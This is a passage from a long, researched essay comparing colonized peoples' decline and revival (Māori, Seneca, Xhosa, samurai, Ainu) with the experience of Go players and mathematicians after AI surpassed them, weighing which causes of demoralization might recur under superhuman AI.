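These figures exaggerate the biological growth since 1896, when officials counted people of mainly Māori descent. Even recent growth partly reflects changes in how people describe themselves and how well the census reaches them. The number identifying as Māori rose by 14.4 per cent between 2018 and 2023, but Figure.NZ's *Estimated and projected Māori population in New Zealand* shows a projected rise of less than 4 per cent over the next three years. A growing readiness to identify as Māori is also a sign of revival, but a different kind from falling mortality.

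### Language nests and the Treaty

The Māori language declined while the population was recovering. From 1867 the government required its Māori schools to teach in English, and teachers often punished children for speaking Māori. After 1945 most Māori families moved to towns, where parents often spoke English to their children to help them get ahead. A survey in the 1970s found about 70,000 fluent speakers of Māori, mostly middle-aged or older, and very few young children learning it at home.

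In 1982 Māori communities opened the first kōhanga reo, or language nest, a preschool where fluent older people spoke only Māori to small children. More than 400 nests had opened by 1985. Some parents found that their children lost the language at ordinary schools, so they started their own Māori-language schools. In most of these cases the communities acted first and the state provided funding or recognition later.

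Legal change came through the Treaty. After years of protest, Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear complaints that the government had broken the Treaty, and in 1985 allowed it to consider complaints going back to 1840. In 1986 the Tribunal agreed with Māori claimants that their language was a treasure the Crown had promised to protect. Parliament made Māori an official language the following year.

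The Tribunal's findings also helped tribes negotiate land settlements. Waikato-Tainui in 1995 and Ngāi Tahu in 1998 each received an apology and a settlement worth NZ$170 million, which they have since invested through their own organizations. Each settlement was worth a small fraction of what the tribe had lost.

The language is more secure than it was in 1982, but still vulnerable. In 2023, 213,849 New Zealanders, including many learners who are not Māori, said they could hold an everyday conversation in Māori, 15 per cent more than in 2018. Among Māori themselves, the share who could do so fell from about 25 per cent in 2001 to 21 per cent in 2013. The total can rise while this share falls, especially when the Māori population is growing quickly. Trends in the share are hard to follow because people may report their ethnicity differently from one occasion to another, as Figure.NZ's *Languages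 that Māori people in New Zealand can speak* warns.

Cultural revival has not closed the gap in health. Māori life expectancy was still about seven years below that of other New Zealanders in 2017–2019. Māori also die by suicide considerably more often, though until about the 1980s they did so less often. Suicide among young Māori men then rose while the language nests were spreading. During the same period, economic reforms closed many of the factories, forestry operations and railway workshops that employed Māori, and by 1992 about a quarter of the Māori workforce was unemployed.

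This timing counts against any claim that cultural revival by itself prevents suicide. But the young men who died had grown up before the nests opened, and the rise might have been steeper without the revival. The rise also fits the Canadian evidence that income matters as well as cultural continuity.

### What revival required

Both revivals depended on older people who remembered the ceremonies or the language. Handsome Lake built his religion around ceremonies that the Seneca already knew, and his preachers kept his teachings in memory for decades. The Māori language nests could not have worked without fluent grandparents, and thirty years later there would have been far fewer of them. Written records can partly replace living speakers, though learning from them is slower and harder. The Myaamia, or Miami, people of the American Midwest used old documents to begin reviving their language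 in the 1990s, decades after the last fluent speaker died.

Land gave people somewhere to rebuild, and legal standing gave them a way to defend it. In 1819 the land speculator David Ogden wanted the Seneca moved off most of their remaining 220,000 acres, and federal officials suggested they go to Arkansas. Red Jacket and other leaders cited the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua and refused to sell. Most Seneca were able to stay in New York. The Treaty of Waitangi was similarly useful to Māori, although the government had ignored it for much of the time since it was signed.

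Both peoples also created and ran their own new institutions. The Longhouse preachers answered to a council of preachers, and Māori families and elders ran the language nests. Māori tribes now have their own census data platform, Te Whata. RNZ reports that each tribe has a steward for its own figures on the platform.

Both revivals also needed time. The Seneca took more than a generation to settle the wording of Handsome Lake's teachings, and the Māori language gained official status almost a century after the Māori population reached its low point. The Xhosa still had elders, chiefs and some land in 1856, so having these did not guarantee success. But their herds were dying, and lungsickness could return eighteen months after an owner thought the danger had passed. They had little chance to try a remedy on a small scale before committing to it.

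A people can recover its culture without recovering much power. Jefferson praised Seneca sobriety in November 1802. Less than four months later, according to Dennis, he wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native people fall into debt, because they would then sell land. Dennis argues that men like Ogden found the Seneca troublesome because they were adapting so well. In 1838 a fraudulent treaty took all their remaining reservations, and a compromise in 1842 returned some of them but not Buffalo Creek. In the 1960s the federal government flooded about 10,000 acres of the Allegany reservation behind the Kinzua Dam, despite the 1794 treaty. The water covered Cold Spring, and the congregation moved its longhouse to higher ground.

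Māori have regained more power than the Seneca. They have tribal companies, seats in Parliament and a recognized place in law. But Parliament can still undo much of this by an ordinary vote. In 2022 it created a Māori Health Authority to plan and pay for services that might narrow the gap in life expectancy. It abolished the authority in 2024, after a change of government.

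## Go players and mathematicians after AI surpassed them

Every people discussed so far was outdone by more powerful humans and also suffered disease, loss of land or rule by outsiders, so the effects of being outdone are hard to separate from the rest. AI now exceeds professional Go players and research mathematicians at the skill that defines them, but they have not suffered those other harms. If being outclassed is enough to demoralize a community, these two groups should show signs of it.

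### Go after AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, with 18 international and 32 domestic victories (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide*, 2019). He explained that even if he became the best player through "frantic efforts" he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He thought even his one win had probably come from a bug in the program.

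This is close to HackerNoon's story of the hunter and the rifle. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that Lee told The New York Times in 2024 that people used to be in awe of originality, and that much of this had vanished since AI appeared. It adds that he had retired because he no longer enjoyed the game. But he kept competing for more than three years after the defeat, and by 2019 most of the world's best players were much younger than he was. In a 2020 television interview, which Asia Business Daily also covered, he said that AlphaGo had influenced his decision, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused the decision.

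Other professionals learned from the machines. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to estimate how good each move was compared with the program's own choice. Human play became significantly better after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these were good more often than new moves had been in the past.

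Part of the gain may be imitation, because players can memorize a program's openings and the researchers judged quality by a program's standards. Still, demoralized professionals would hardly have studied hard enough to improve. Lee's account is compatible with these results, since players as a group can find better moves while each gets less admiration for originality. Neither the results nor Lee's account shows whether amateurs enjoy Go less than before or whether fewer children take it up.

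Chess players went through this earlier, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, observes that chess has never been more popular. One of his readers, Jason Polak, answers that computers have made the world championship less interesting by making it a matter of technical preparation. He thinks this is why people now practise Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position so memorized openings are useless. Both could be right, since a game can gain casual players while its top level gets duller.

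### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematicians have had much less time to adjust. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A singularity is a point where a solution breaks down, for instance because a speed becomes infinite. The result settled one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest open questions in mathematics. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

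Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but argued that the companies' race to solve them is harming mathematics.

Many of their colleagues were already using the tools. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and that 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half acknowledged AI use, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

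### What mathematicians are afraid of losing

András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician who admits he fears for his own job, objects in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that many public statements confuse such fears with the purpose of mathematical research. The complaints also need separating because distress about lost rank would support HackerNoon's argument, whereas anger about who runs the field would be closer to the grievances of people under colonial rule.

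The medallists object mostly that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, the solution of a famous problem nearly always contained a new idea, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified for years until a student could learn it from a textbook. If a machine supplies the solution and nobody discusses and simplifies it, the problem is solved but mathematicians don't understand more than before.

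Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages and can't be fully absorbed by any individual, and he expects whole communities to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. This is a good answer to worries about length and difficulty, but it doesn't address speed, since group theorists had decades for one classification while OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts in a day.

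Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, refused to sign the letter for a different reason. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) says that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems. He does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, the medallists understate the loss for people like him, because solving the problem is their goal and a machine that solves it takes that away from them.

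Gowers has already lost something of this sort. His group at Cambridge was trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without those insights, so "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared". He still thinks it is worth studying how people prove theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis uses one of his own theorems to argue that the hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state, not proving it. This is reassuring only while AI is worse than people at finding concepts, which would not be true of a superhuman AI.

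The worry about students is more concrete. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and found that every number in the next row was 6. He later found a similar rule for every power. He proved nothing about Fermat's theorem, but when his teachers covered the topic years later, he understood it far better than he otherwise would have.

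A child can still do this, but now has an easier option. In 정's *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (2026), a Korean news report on the declaration, Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, says language models are too strong a temptation for students who should be struggling with exercises. A student who asks for a solution gets one answer and misses the other ways of seeing the problem. One researcher told the journalist Peter Hall that AI can automate the kind of work she would normally give to graduate students. Another, Ananth, was glad to be past that stage and worried "for the current crop". Ragavan, a third-year doctoral student, was calmer, although he said he did research in a completely different way than he had two months earlier.

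Disputes about credit affect jobs as well as pride. Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) insist in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* that credit and responsibility belong only to humans, and complain that models often reuse published ideas without citing them. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, but several mathematicians declined to sign it because they would sometimes list an AI as an author. Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, answers in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that limiting authorship to humans is a political position and does not follow from a universal concept of an author.

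The blog Computational Complexity (2026) proposes that a company using a secret model should sign the paper, but that once the company releases the model to the public, the model is a tool and only the person using it is an author. The companies have no common practice. According to Quanta's article on authorship, OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic names its model Claude as the author. Mathematicians' quarrels over credit suggest that they still care about merit, an idea The Point's editors feared AI would wear away.

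Much of the anger concerns who decides what mathematics is for. The Leiden document warns that researchers may choose questions because machines can handle them, and notes that mathematicians have no say in company decisions that increasingly shape their field. Tao writes, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that AI is using up the supply of good open problems. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" it. This gives mathematicians a reason to hide promising ideas, which would break with centuries of open science.

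Tao had been optimistic about AI. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before. He now describes companies racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society". This is a complaint about lost agency, and a company that hired 10,000 gifted people to work on other mathematicians' problems would provoke much the same reaction.

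Hardly anyone complains openly about losing rank, though people who feel the loss may prefer not to say so. Some of the critics have little to gain personally. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a "fantastic tool" for him at this stage of his career and has used it to prove new theorems. But he wants mathematicians to protect the field before something irreplaceable is lost. The Next Web reports that Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, avoids AI in his own thinking. In the longer statement on the University of Edinburgh's website, he compares mathematical ideas to children, whom he would not want AI to educate.

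### How widespread is the discouragement?

More than 7,000 people signed the medallists' declaration within a week, and the Leiden Declaration has 2,616 signatories. These numbers are weak evidence of the mood of the whole profession, because signing takes little effort and the people who sign are those who already care.

A dispute at the California Institute of Technology gives a slightly better idea of how opinion divides. In August 2026 a few undergraduates planned a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours, and Anthropic promised them $1 million in computing credits. Tasmin Chu, a graduate student, wrote an open letter asking them to suspend it. According to an organizer quoted in Quanta Magazine, 2,000 mathematicians signed the letter and 2,000 people applied to take part or judge.

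Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, then got the two sides talking. OpenAI and Anthropic dropped out as sponsors, and the students changed the aim from solving open problems to finding new proofs of old results. After the 40 hours, some teams would spend two months improving and writing up their work with mentors. One organizer began collecting long proofs that are hard to understand, including one that fills a 1963 issue of a journal.

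Doctoral enrolment would be a better measure of morale than signatures, because choosing a doctorate commits a person for years. It cannot show much yet, since most students who began doctorates in autumn 2026 had applied the previous winter, when fewer than one preprint in twenty mentioned AI. Working mathematicians have adopted AI quickly because they find it useful or feel they must keep up, and they could be unhappy in either case.

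So far, mathematicians have mostly responded by arguing and organizing. Some founded an Association for Human Mathematics, which they had begun planning before the Navier–Stokes result. People who had lost all sense of purpose would be unlikely to do that. But their response could still change, since they have had only a few months and Lee gave up Go more than three years after losing to AlphaGo.

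### Lederman on the end of discovery

Lederman, who teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, considers the best case, in which AI meets every important need and does all work better than people can. He has had fits of dread about such a world since ChatGPT appeared, but he argues that it could be much better than the present one.

One argument for dreading superhuman AI is that each discovery can be made first only once. Only one expedition could be the first to reach the South Pole, and Robert Scott was devastated to find that Roald Amundsen had got there a month before him. If machines make every discovery, no one can live a life of discovery, and if discovery is valuable in itself, humanity will have lost something it cannot replace.

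Lederman argues that a discovery is valuable for what it brings about, such as understanding, joy or the relief of suffering, and that being first has no value in itself. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had been any worse, because he would still have saved all those people.

The example doesn't fully support his argument, because the alien never brought penicillin to Earth and people still needed Fleming. A scientist who rediscovers a drug that AI has already put in every pharmacy saves nobody. Being first may not matter, but whether anyone needs a person's work could matter a great deal.

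Lederman grants that meeting other people's needs makes a life go well, so the end of needed work would be a real loss. But he thinks other goods could more than make up for it. He argues, as Danaher does, that most jobs are bad for the people who do them, and he finds it strangely narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprives someone of the chance to be a hero. People would still have love, friendship and art. They could take on what the philosopher Bernard Suits called "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles", such as marathons and chess. They could also seek understanding for its own sake, even of things someone else had already worked out. Gowers did this with the cubes when he was 11, not knowing that Leonhard Euler had settled that case two centuries earlier.

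None of this comforts Lederman personally, because he trained to produce knowledge, not just to acquire it. He sympathizes with Lee. He compares his feelings to those of old people in Val Camonica, an Italian valley whose dialects have words for chestnuts at every stage of preparation. They grieve as the dialects die out, but they don't want to go back fifty years, when meals were less certain. He also has a fear that games would not relieve, which is that he might not be able to follow a superintelligence's work at all, whereas he can now follow humanity's great projects well enough to feel part of them.

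He expects the next generation to manage because they will know how to live in such a world. The Arctic suicide figures are a reason for caution. Growing up after the change did not protect young Inuit, although governments had also taken over their families' lives. Lederman also quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless. The Crow went through that change, and Pretty Shield, who survived it, found the new life hard to understand.

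Lederman's readers disagree about how typical he is. Polak thinks that most people cannot find meaning in games and need objectives that matter beyond them. Lederman replies that academics are probably worse than others at this, because they love their jobs and look for value in little else. Hyman Rosen, who retired four years ago, writes that he is happy watching films and playing video games, and does not look for meaning at all. His case supports Lederman, though Rosen had a working life first and lives in a society that regards retirement as normal. Another reader, Dave, worries more about whether people will have food and shelter. Lederman agrees that sharing the gains from AI is the more urgent problem.

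### Contests that leave machines out

Lederman points out that nobody gave up the high jump when aeroplanes arrived. Polak thinks the comparison fails because spectators want to see a person jump, while people want the finished product from intellectual work. Lederman answers that people might come to value the human activity of thinking too.

Go and chess players already compete on those terms. Organizers forbid them to consult programs during a game, so a title still shows that the winner beat the other people who entered. This works because nobody needs the moves for anything outside the game. Organizers do have to police the ban, because an ordinary phone can now run a chess program stronger than any human.

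A theorem is different, because people can use it wherever it came from. An engineer who needs a result has no reason to wait for a human proof, and a ban on AI at universities would not stop OpenAI from publishing. Honours also run out faster in research, because the Navier–Stokes prize could be won only once, while Go players can win the same tournament again next year.

The Mathathon's new format is one way mathematicians can still protect parts of their work, since a theorem can have any number of proofs and a clearer one is still useful. Mathematicians also gave up an earlier skill, calculating by hand, without much regret. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of π that he had calculated by hand, with a mistake at about the 527th. He spent years on a table of reciprocals that a machine of the 1940s could have made in a day. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but does not grieve for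 the lost skill. However, mathematicians who stopped calculating still had proofs to find, and superhuman AI would be better at whatever they turned to next.

Protected contests may also preserve players' rank better than the meaning they find in playing. Go's human tournaments were intact in 2019, and Lee could have kept winning money and honour in them, but he retired because being the best human no longer gave him what he had wanted.

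Both groups also live in societies that people still run. Human sponsors pay for Go tournaments, and universities run by people employ most research mathematicians. A discouraged player or mathematician can teach or take up other work that somebody needs. When the Caltech students and their critics quarreled, they could settle the dispute among themselves and find new sponsors within weeks. Neither group's experience can show how people would cope if AI also did the other jobs, controlled the money and made the decisions.

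## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Go players and mathematicians lost their lead in one skill and little else. Colonized peoples usually lost several things at once, but different peoples lost different things, so comparing them helps narrow down what caused the harm. In the table, the self-government column refers to the period when the harm appeared. The last column rates how well the evidence identifies a cause, and this rating can be low even where the events are well known.

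| People | Epidemic or violence | Land lost | Central institution removed | Status overturned | Self-government kept | Outcome | Evidence about causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Smallpox, war | Over 90% | Yes, intertribal war | Yes, young warriors | Very little | Grief and a brief revolt; language and ceremonies survive | Weak |
| Simbo | Gonorrhoea, naval attacks | None reported | Yes, head-hunting | Probably, warriors | No, after about 1900 | Births fell before the ban; population later recovered | Good for births, weak for morale |
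| Yir Yoront and neighbours | Shootings in 1864 | Some, to cattle stations | No, but trade gatherings weakened | Yes, older men | No | Beliefs lasted; heavy drinking and violence by 1988 | Moderate |
| Siane | Dysentery, local wars | None before 1945 | No | No, leaders gained | Yes, until about 1945 | Bigger weddings and wars | Fairly good, for 12 years |
| Inuit and Yup'ik | Tuberculosis, other epidemics | Many families moved to settlements | No, hunting continued | Partly, hunters | No, from the 1950s | Youth suicide rose about a generation later | Good for timing |
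| Urapmin | None reported | None reported | Yes, by their own choice | Yes | Partly | Mass conversion, lasting sense of sin | Moderate |
| British Columbia First Nations | Not compared | Most | Ceremonies outlawed | Not compared | Varied by band | Fewer youth suicides where bands had more control | Moderate |
| Eastern Cherokee | Removal of most Cherokee in the 1830s | Most | Not studied | Not studied | Yes | Children's behaviour improved after casino payments | Strong, for income |
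| Seneca | War, burned towns | Nearly all | Partly, war and diplomacy | Yes, warriors and hunters | Largely | Drinking and witch-hunts, then revival | Moderate |
| Xhosa | War, cattle disease | Much before 1856, more after | No | Unclear | Partly | Cattle-killing and famine | Moderate |
| Māori | Epidemics, musket wars | Over 80% | Partly, language in schools | Unclear | Little, later more | Population and language revived; health gap remains | Good for population |

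Fewer births, youth suicide, drinking and religious conversion are too different to count as one condition, and a people could have one without the others. None of these peoples is known to have followed HackerNoon's chain in order, from being outdone to losing confidence, losing purpose and having fewer births.

Long-lasting harm mostly occurred under outside rule. The Siane had the new tools but were not under outside rule, and they showed little sign of such harm. But the Seneca were drinking heavily while they still largely governed themselves, and the Xhosa still had a king and chiefs when they killed their cattle. Both peoples had recently lost wars and land. Evidently, having its own leaders does not protect a people whose circumstances are bad enough.

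Loss of status affected each society differently. It led to a revolt among the Crow, family quarrels on Cape York, and a new religion among the Urapmin. These are signs of distress, but people who rebel or convert still care about something.

The effect of losing a central institution is hard to separate from the effect of losing independence, because a government can ban an institution only after it has gained power over the people. The Urapmin are the exception, because they gave up their old religion themselves.

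### Japan after 1853

Of these peoples, only the Siane kept both their land and their government after meeting far better technology, and only for about twelve years. Japan kept both for decades. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with steam warships that Japan could not match, and demanded that it open its ports. Over the next five years the shogun's government signed treaties that exempted foreigners from Japanese courts and limited the tariffs Japan could charge. The treaties were humiliating, but no foreign power governed Japan or took its farmland.

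Japan had advantages that most colonized peoples lacked. It had more than 30 million people, a tax system and a large body of educated officials. Smallpox had been common there for centuries, so contact did not cause the population to collapse. The Western powers also wanted trade with Japan more than they wanted territory.

In 1868 forces from a group of domains, the territories of regional lords, overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name. Samurai Archives' *Meiji period* describes how the new government abolished the domains in 1871 and sent some of its most senior officials on a two-year tour of the United States and Europe. Japan then chose among competing foreign models, whereas a Yir Yoront man who wanted a steel axe had only one mission to ask. Japan based its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and later on Germany's. It hired foreign engineers and teachers on contracts,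 and replaced them as Japanese people learned the work.

Japan is strong evidence that technological inferiority alone need not demoralize a society. It is weaker evidence that self-government made the difference, because Japan's size and resistance to disease also helped. But events in Hokkaido suggest that control mattered. The same government that was modernizing Japan gave this northern island, the homeland of the Ainu, to Japanese settlers and restricted the Ainu's deer hunting and salmon fishing. The Ainu could not choose what to adopt, and they became poor and nearly lost their language.

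### What happened to the samurai

The samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, lost their role even though Japan kept its independence. They numbered about 1.8 million with their families. For two and a half centuries they had received stipends and held the right to wear two swords, although long peace had made many of them more officials than fighters. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, which opened soldiering to commoners.

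Stipends were then consuming up to half of state revenue, according to Samurai Archives. The government taxed the stipends and offered to exchange them for bonds. In December 1873, it offered samurai with smaller stipends a grant, half in cash and half in government certificates, if they gave up their stipends, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*. In 1876, the government made the exchange compulsory and banned everyone except former lords, soldiers and police from wearing swords in public.

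Several groups of former samurai rebelled. The largest revolt began in January 1877 in Satsuma, in the far south-west, under Saigō Takamori, who had helped bring the new government to power. A largely conscript army defeated the rebels by September. According to Samurai Archives, many scholars treat the loss of stipends and other privileges as the main cause of the revolts. The timing supports this view, because the Satsuma revolt came 24 years after Perry's arrival but only months after the stipends ended.

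Other samurai did well. Men from the lower ranks of the class led the new government, and many more became army officers, policemen and teachers. Even among the shogun's retainers, who had been on the losing side of a civil war, many found other work. Nakamura divides these retainers into four groups: those who joined the new government early, those who submitted once it was winning, those who followed the shogun's family to a smaller domain at Shizuoka, and those who gave up their rank to become farmers or merchants.

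A society can therefore keep control of its affairs while one class within it loses its purpose. The samurai lost theirs because a government run by other samurai needed the money and preferred a different kind of army. The displaced samurai could still use their ability to read, keep accounts and give orders, which probably did as much as the bonds to prevent a wider revolt.

### Past losses or present conditions?

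Researchers disagree about whether distress in Indigenous communities today comes from what earlier generations lost or from continuing poverty, discrimination and outside control. If present conditions are mainly responsible, high rates of suicide a century after contact are weak evidence about the effect of losing a culture.

Maria Yellow Horse Brave Heart, a Lakota social worker, introduced the idea of historical trauma. Brave Heart and DeBruyn (1998) argue in *The American Indian Holocaust* that American Indians were never able to mourn properly for the relatives, land and culture they lost. The government banned mourning ceremonies, and other Americans thought Indians too stoic to need them. Boarding schools taught children to be ashamed of their families and gave them no model for raising children of their own. The unresolved grief then passed from parents to children, as some psychoanalysts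 believed had happened in the families of Holocaust survivors.

One of their patients, a 15-year-old Pueblo girl, had taken an overdose of aspirin. She said she could not burden her parents with her problems because they had suffered so much at boarding school. Her story plausibly shows harm passing between generations, but her parents were alive and in pain, so it does not show that a loss can keep hurting people after everyone who experienced it has died. Research on Holocaust families suggests that the effect may fade. Nagata, Kim and Gone (2024), in *Intergenerational Transmission of Ethnoracial Historical Trauma in the United States*, cite a review that found more post-traumatic stress symptoms among survivors' children than in comparison groups, but no evidence of this among their grandchildren.

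The psychologist Joseph Gone, a member of the Aaniiih (Gros Ventre) people of Montana, values the idea of historical trauma but doubts that it works as a scientific theory. In *Indigenous Historical Trauma* (2023), he explains that it relieves people of self-blame and gives clinics a reason to offer traditional ceremonies. But people in distress also look to the past for explanations, so a therapist cannot easily tell whether an old loss caused a patient's suffering or whether the patient later came to explain it that way.

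The statistical studies have the same weakness. *The Impact of Historical Trauma on Health Outcomes for Indigenous Populations* (Gone, Hartmann and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 of them, most of which linked historical trauma to worse health. Nineteen used questionnaires that asked how often people thought about losses, such as the loss of land or language, or how they felt when they did. A depressed person may well think about such losses more often. The results also conflicted, even within one study. Among 128 Native Hawaiian students, thinking about these losses was directly linked to less substance use, but it was also linked to perceiving more discrimination, which was linked to more substance use.

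Another eleven studies asked whether respondents' relatives had attended residential schools. People with such relatives had worse health on average. This is better evidence because attendance is a fact about the family rather than a state of mind, but it does not show how the harm reached the next generation. Former pupils may have been harsher parents, or they may have had less money. Nagata and colleagues add that researchers usually fail to separate what happened to people's ancestors from what happened to the people themselves.

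In 2014 the psychiatrist Laurence Kirmayer, with Gone and Joshua Moses, argued that continuing structural violence, meaning harm done by unjust laws and institutions, explains persistent suffering better than past trauma does. They suggested the term "postcolonial distress", which does not imply that a whole people is psychologically injured. *American Indian Historical Trauma* (Hartmann, Wendt and colleagues, 2019) traces the disagreement to different ideas of colonization. Researchers who see it as a past event tend to recommend therapy, while those who see it as ongoing want tribes to have more power.

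Australian data give some support to both sides. Thapa, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Population attributable fractions of depression and anxiety*, used a survey of 5,362 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people to estimate how much depression and anxiety would disappear without particular risk factors. Low income accounted for 13.4 per cent of depression, and having no affiliation to a tribal or language group for 12.8 per cent. Recent discrimination accounted for 4.7 per cent of anxiety. These percentages hold only if the risk factors cause the illness, which a single survey cannot establish.

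Past and present causes are also hard to separate because the past ones often produced the present ones. The poverty of Gone's people, the Aaniiih, is partly a result of losing land in 1895. According to Gone, the US government pressed them to give up a strip of land after prospectors found gold there. Mining companies have since taken out more than $100 million, while the Aaniiih got a polluted landscape and occasional work for a couple of dozen people.

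The evidence is better for harm that continues through poverty, control by outsiders and damaged families than for a cultural wound that persists by itself. Cherokee children's behaviour improved within a few years of the casino payments, although their ancestors' history was the same. But people care about more than money. The Lakota, who live in some of the poorest counties in the United States, have refused compensation now worth over $1 billion for the Black Hills because they want the land back (Gone 2026, *Reparations for Indigenous Peoples in the USA and Canada*). Gone thinks returning it might do more for Lakota health than anything else, but nobody has been able to test this.

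### Limits of the sample

Researchers are drawn to disasters, so collapse may look more common than it was. Rivers wrote about Simbo because its population was falling, and people study suicide where there are many suicides. Few outsiders had reason to write a book about a community that took up steel tools, kept its land and carried on. Recoveries may also look more common than they were, because groups that disease or massacre destroyed completely left nobody to start a revival.

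Many of the early witnesses also stood to gain from predicting extinction, because taking Māori or Seneca land seemed less harmful if the people were going to disappear anyway. The Indigenous population of the present-day United States did fall to about 240,000 by the 1890s, but Nagata and colleagues describe officials wondering what to do with peoples who "simply refused to vanish". In the 2020 census, 3.7 million Americans identified solely as American Indian or Alaska Native. Critics of colonial rule, such as Rivers, had their own reason to emphasize how much damage it had done.

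Even a sympathetic account can mislead by what it leaves out. Gone describes addiction, murder and early death in his own family, then warns that this account is selective. It omits the tribe's college, its lawsuits over land, the revival of its language, and relatives who look after one another and make jokes.

His people's history also shows how closely the causes could follow one another. The Aaniiih numbered just under 3,000 in 1855. Measles killed 160 of them in 1865, former allies killed 300 in 1867, and smallpox killed 741 in 1869. The last bison herds were gone by 1884, a mission boarding school opened in 1886, and the government fixed the reservation's boundaries in 1888. By 1895 only 596 people were left. Most of the deaths came before the bison disappeared, but no statistical method could determine how much of the survivors' grief each event caused.

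The causes also made one another worse. Gone points out that epidemics killed more people because colonists had also driven them from their land, which weakened their resistance to disease. Any ranking of the causes can therefore only be approximate.

### Which causes have the most support?

Disease is by far the best-supported cause of the fall in population, with violence second in most places. The use of penicillin on Tabar provides the clearest proof that an infection could reduce births. Disease is a much weaker explanation of lasting despair, because suicide in the Arctic rose after tuberculosis had begun to fall.

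For despair and social breakdown, the cases support the other candidates in this order:

1. Loss of control over land, families and institutions has the broadest support. The evidence includes the timing of suicide in the Arctic, the differences among British Columbia's bands, and the contrast on Cape York between people on cattle stations and people on the reserve. Each of these is open to doubt, but their weaknesses are different.
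2. Poverty is close behind. The Cherokee payments are the best single test of any cause, and income accounts for much of the gap in suicide between First Nations adults and other Canadians. It ranks second mainly because outside control often caused the poverty. Discrimination probably adds to the harm, but the evidence for its separate effect is thinner.
3. The forced removal of a central institution plausibly demoralized people among the Crow and on Simbo. In both places the government was taking away other freedoms too.
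4. Loss of status caused real distress among the Urapmin, older men on Cape York and the samurai. It usually affected one group or led to action, and there is little evidence that it made a whole society give up.
5. Meeting people with better tools or greater skill has the least support. The Siane, Arctic hunters with rifles and Japan all went through it without the predicted collapse. All three could obtain the new tools and learn to use them as well as the foreigners did.

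## Which causes of decline could recur under superhuman AI

People living alongside superhuman AI could lose their status, competence, economic independence or control over their own affairs, even if the AI doesn't spread disease, take land or outlaw ceremonies. The evidence on these four dangers is uneven. For example, researchers have run controlled experiments on skill, but nobody has yet had to live on income from AI profits.

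### Loss of status

In the earlier cases, people lost status to other people. Older men on Cape York had to borrow axes from their wives and sons, and commoners took over soldiering from the samurai. AI could do similar harm if people find it painful to fall behind a machine, or if the machine changes how people rank one another.

Falling behind a machine seems to hurt less than falling behind a person. In experiments published in 2019, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni asked people about workers losing their jobs to a robot or another human. Most preferred a human replacement when the job was someone else's, but leaned towards the robot when the job was their own. Being replaced by a robot threatened their self-worth less but made them worry more about money. These people were mostly imagining the loss of one job in an economy with plenty of others. But Lee Sedol's retirement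 from Go shows that an expert can take a machine's superiority personally, at least if he wants to be the best player, not just the best human player.

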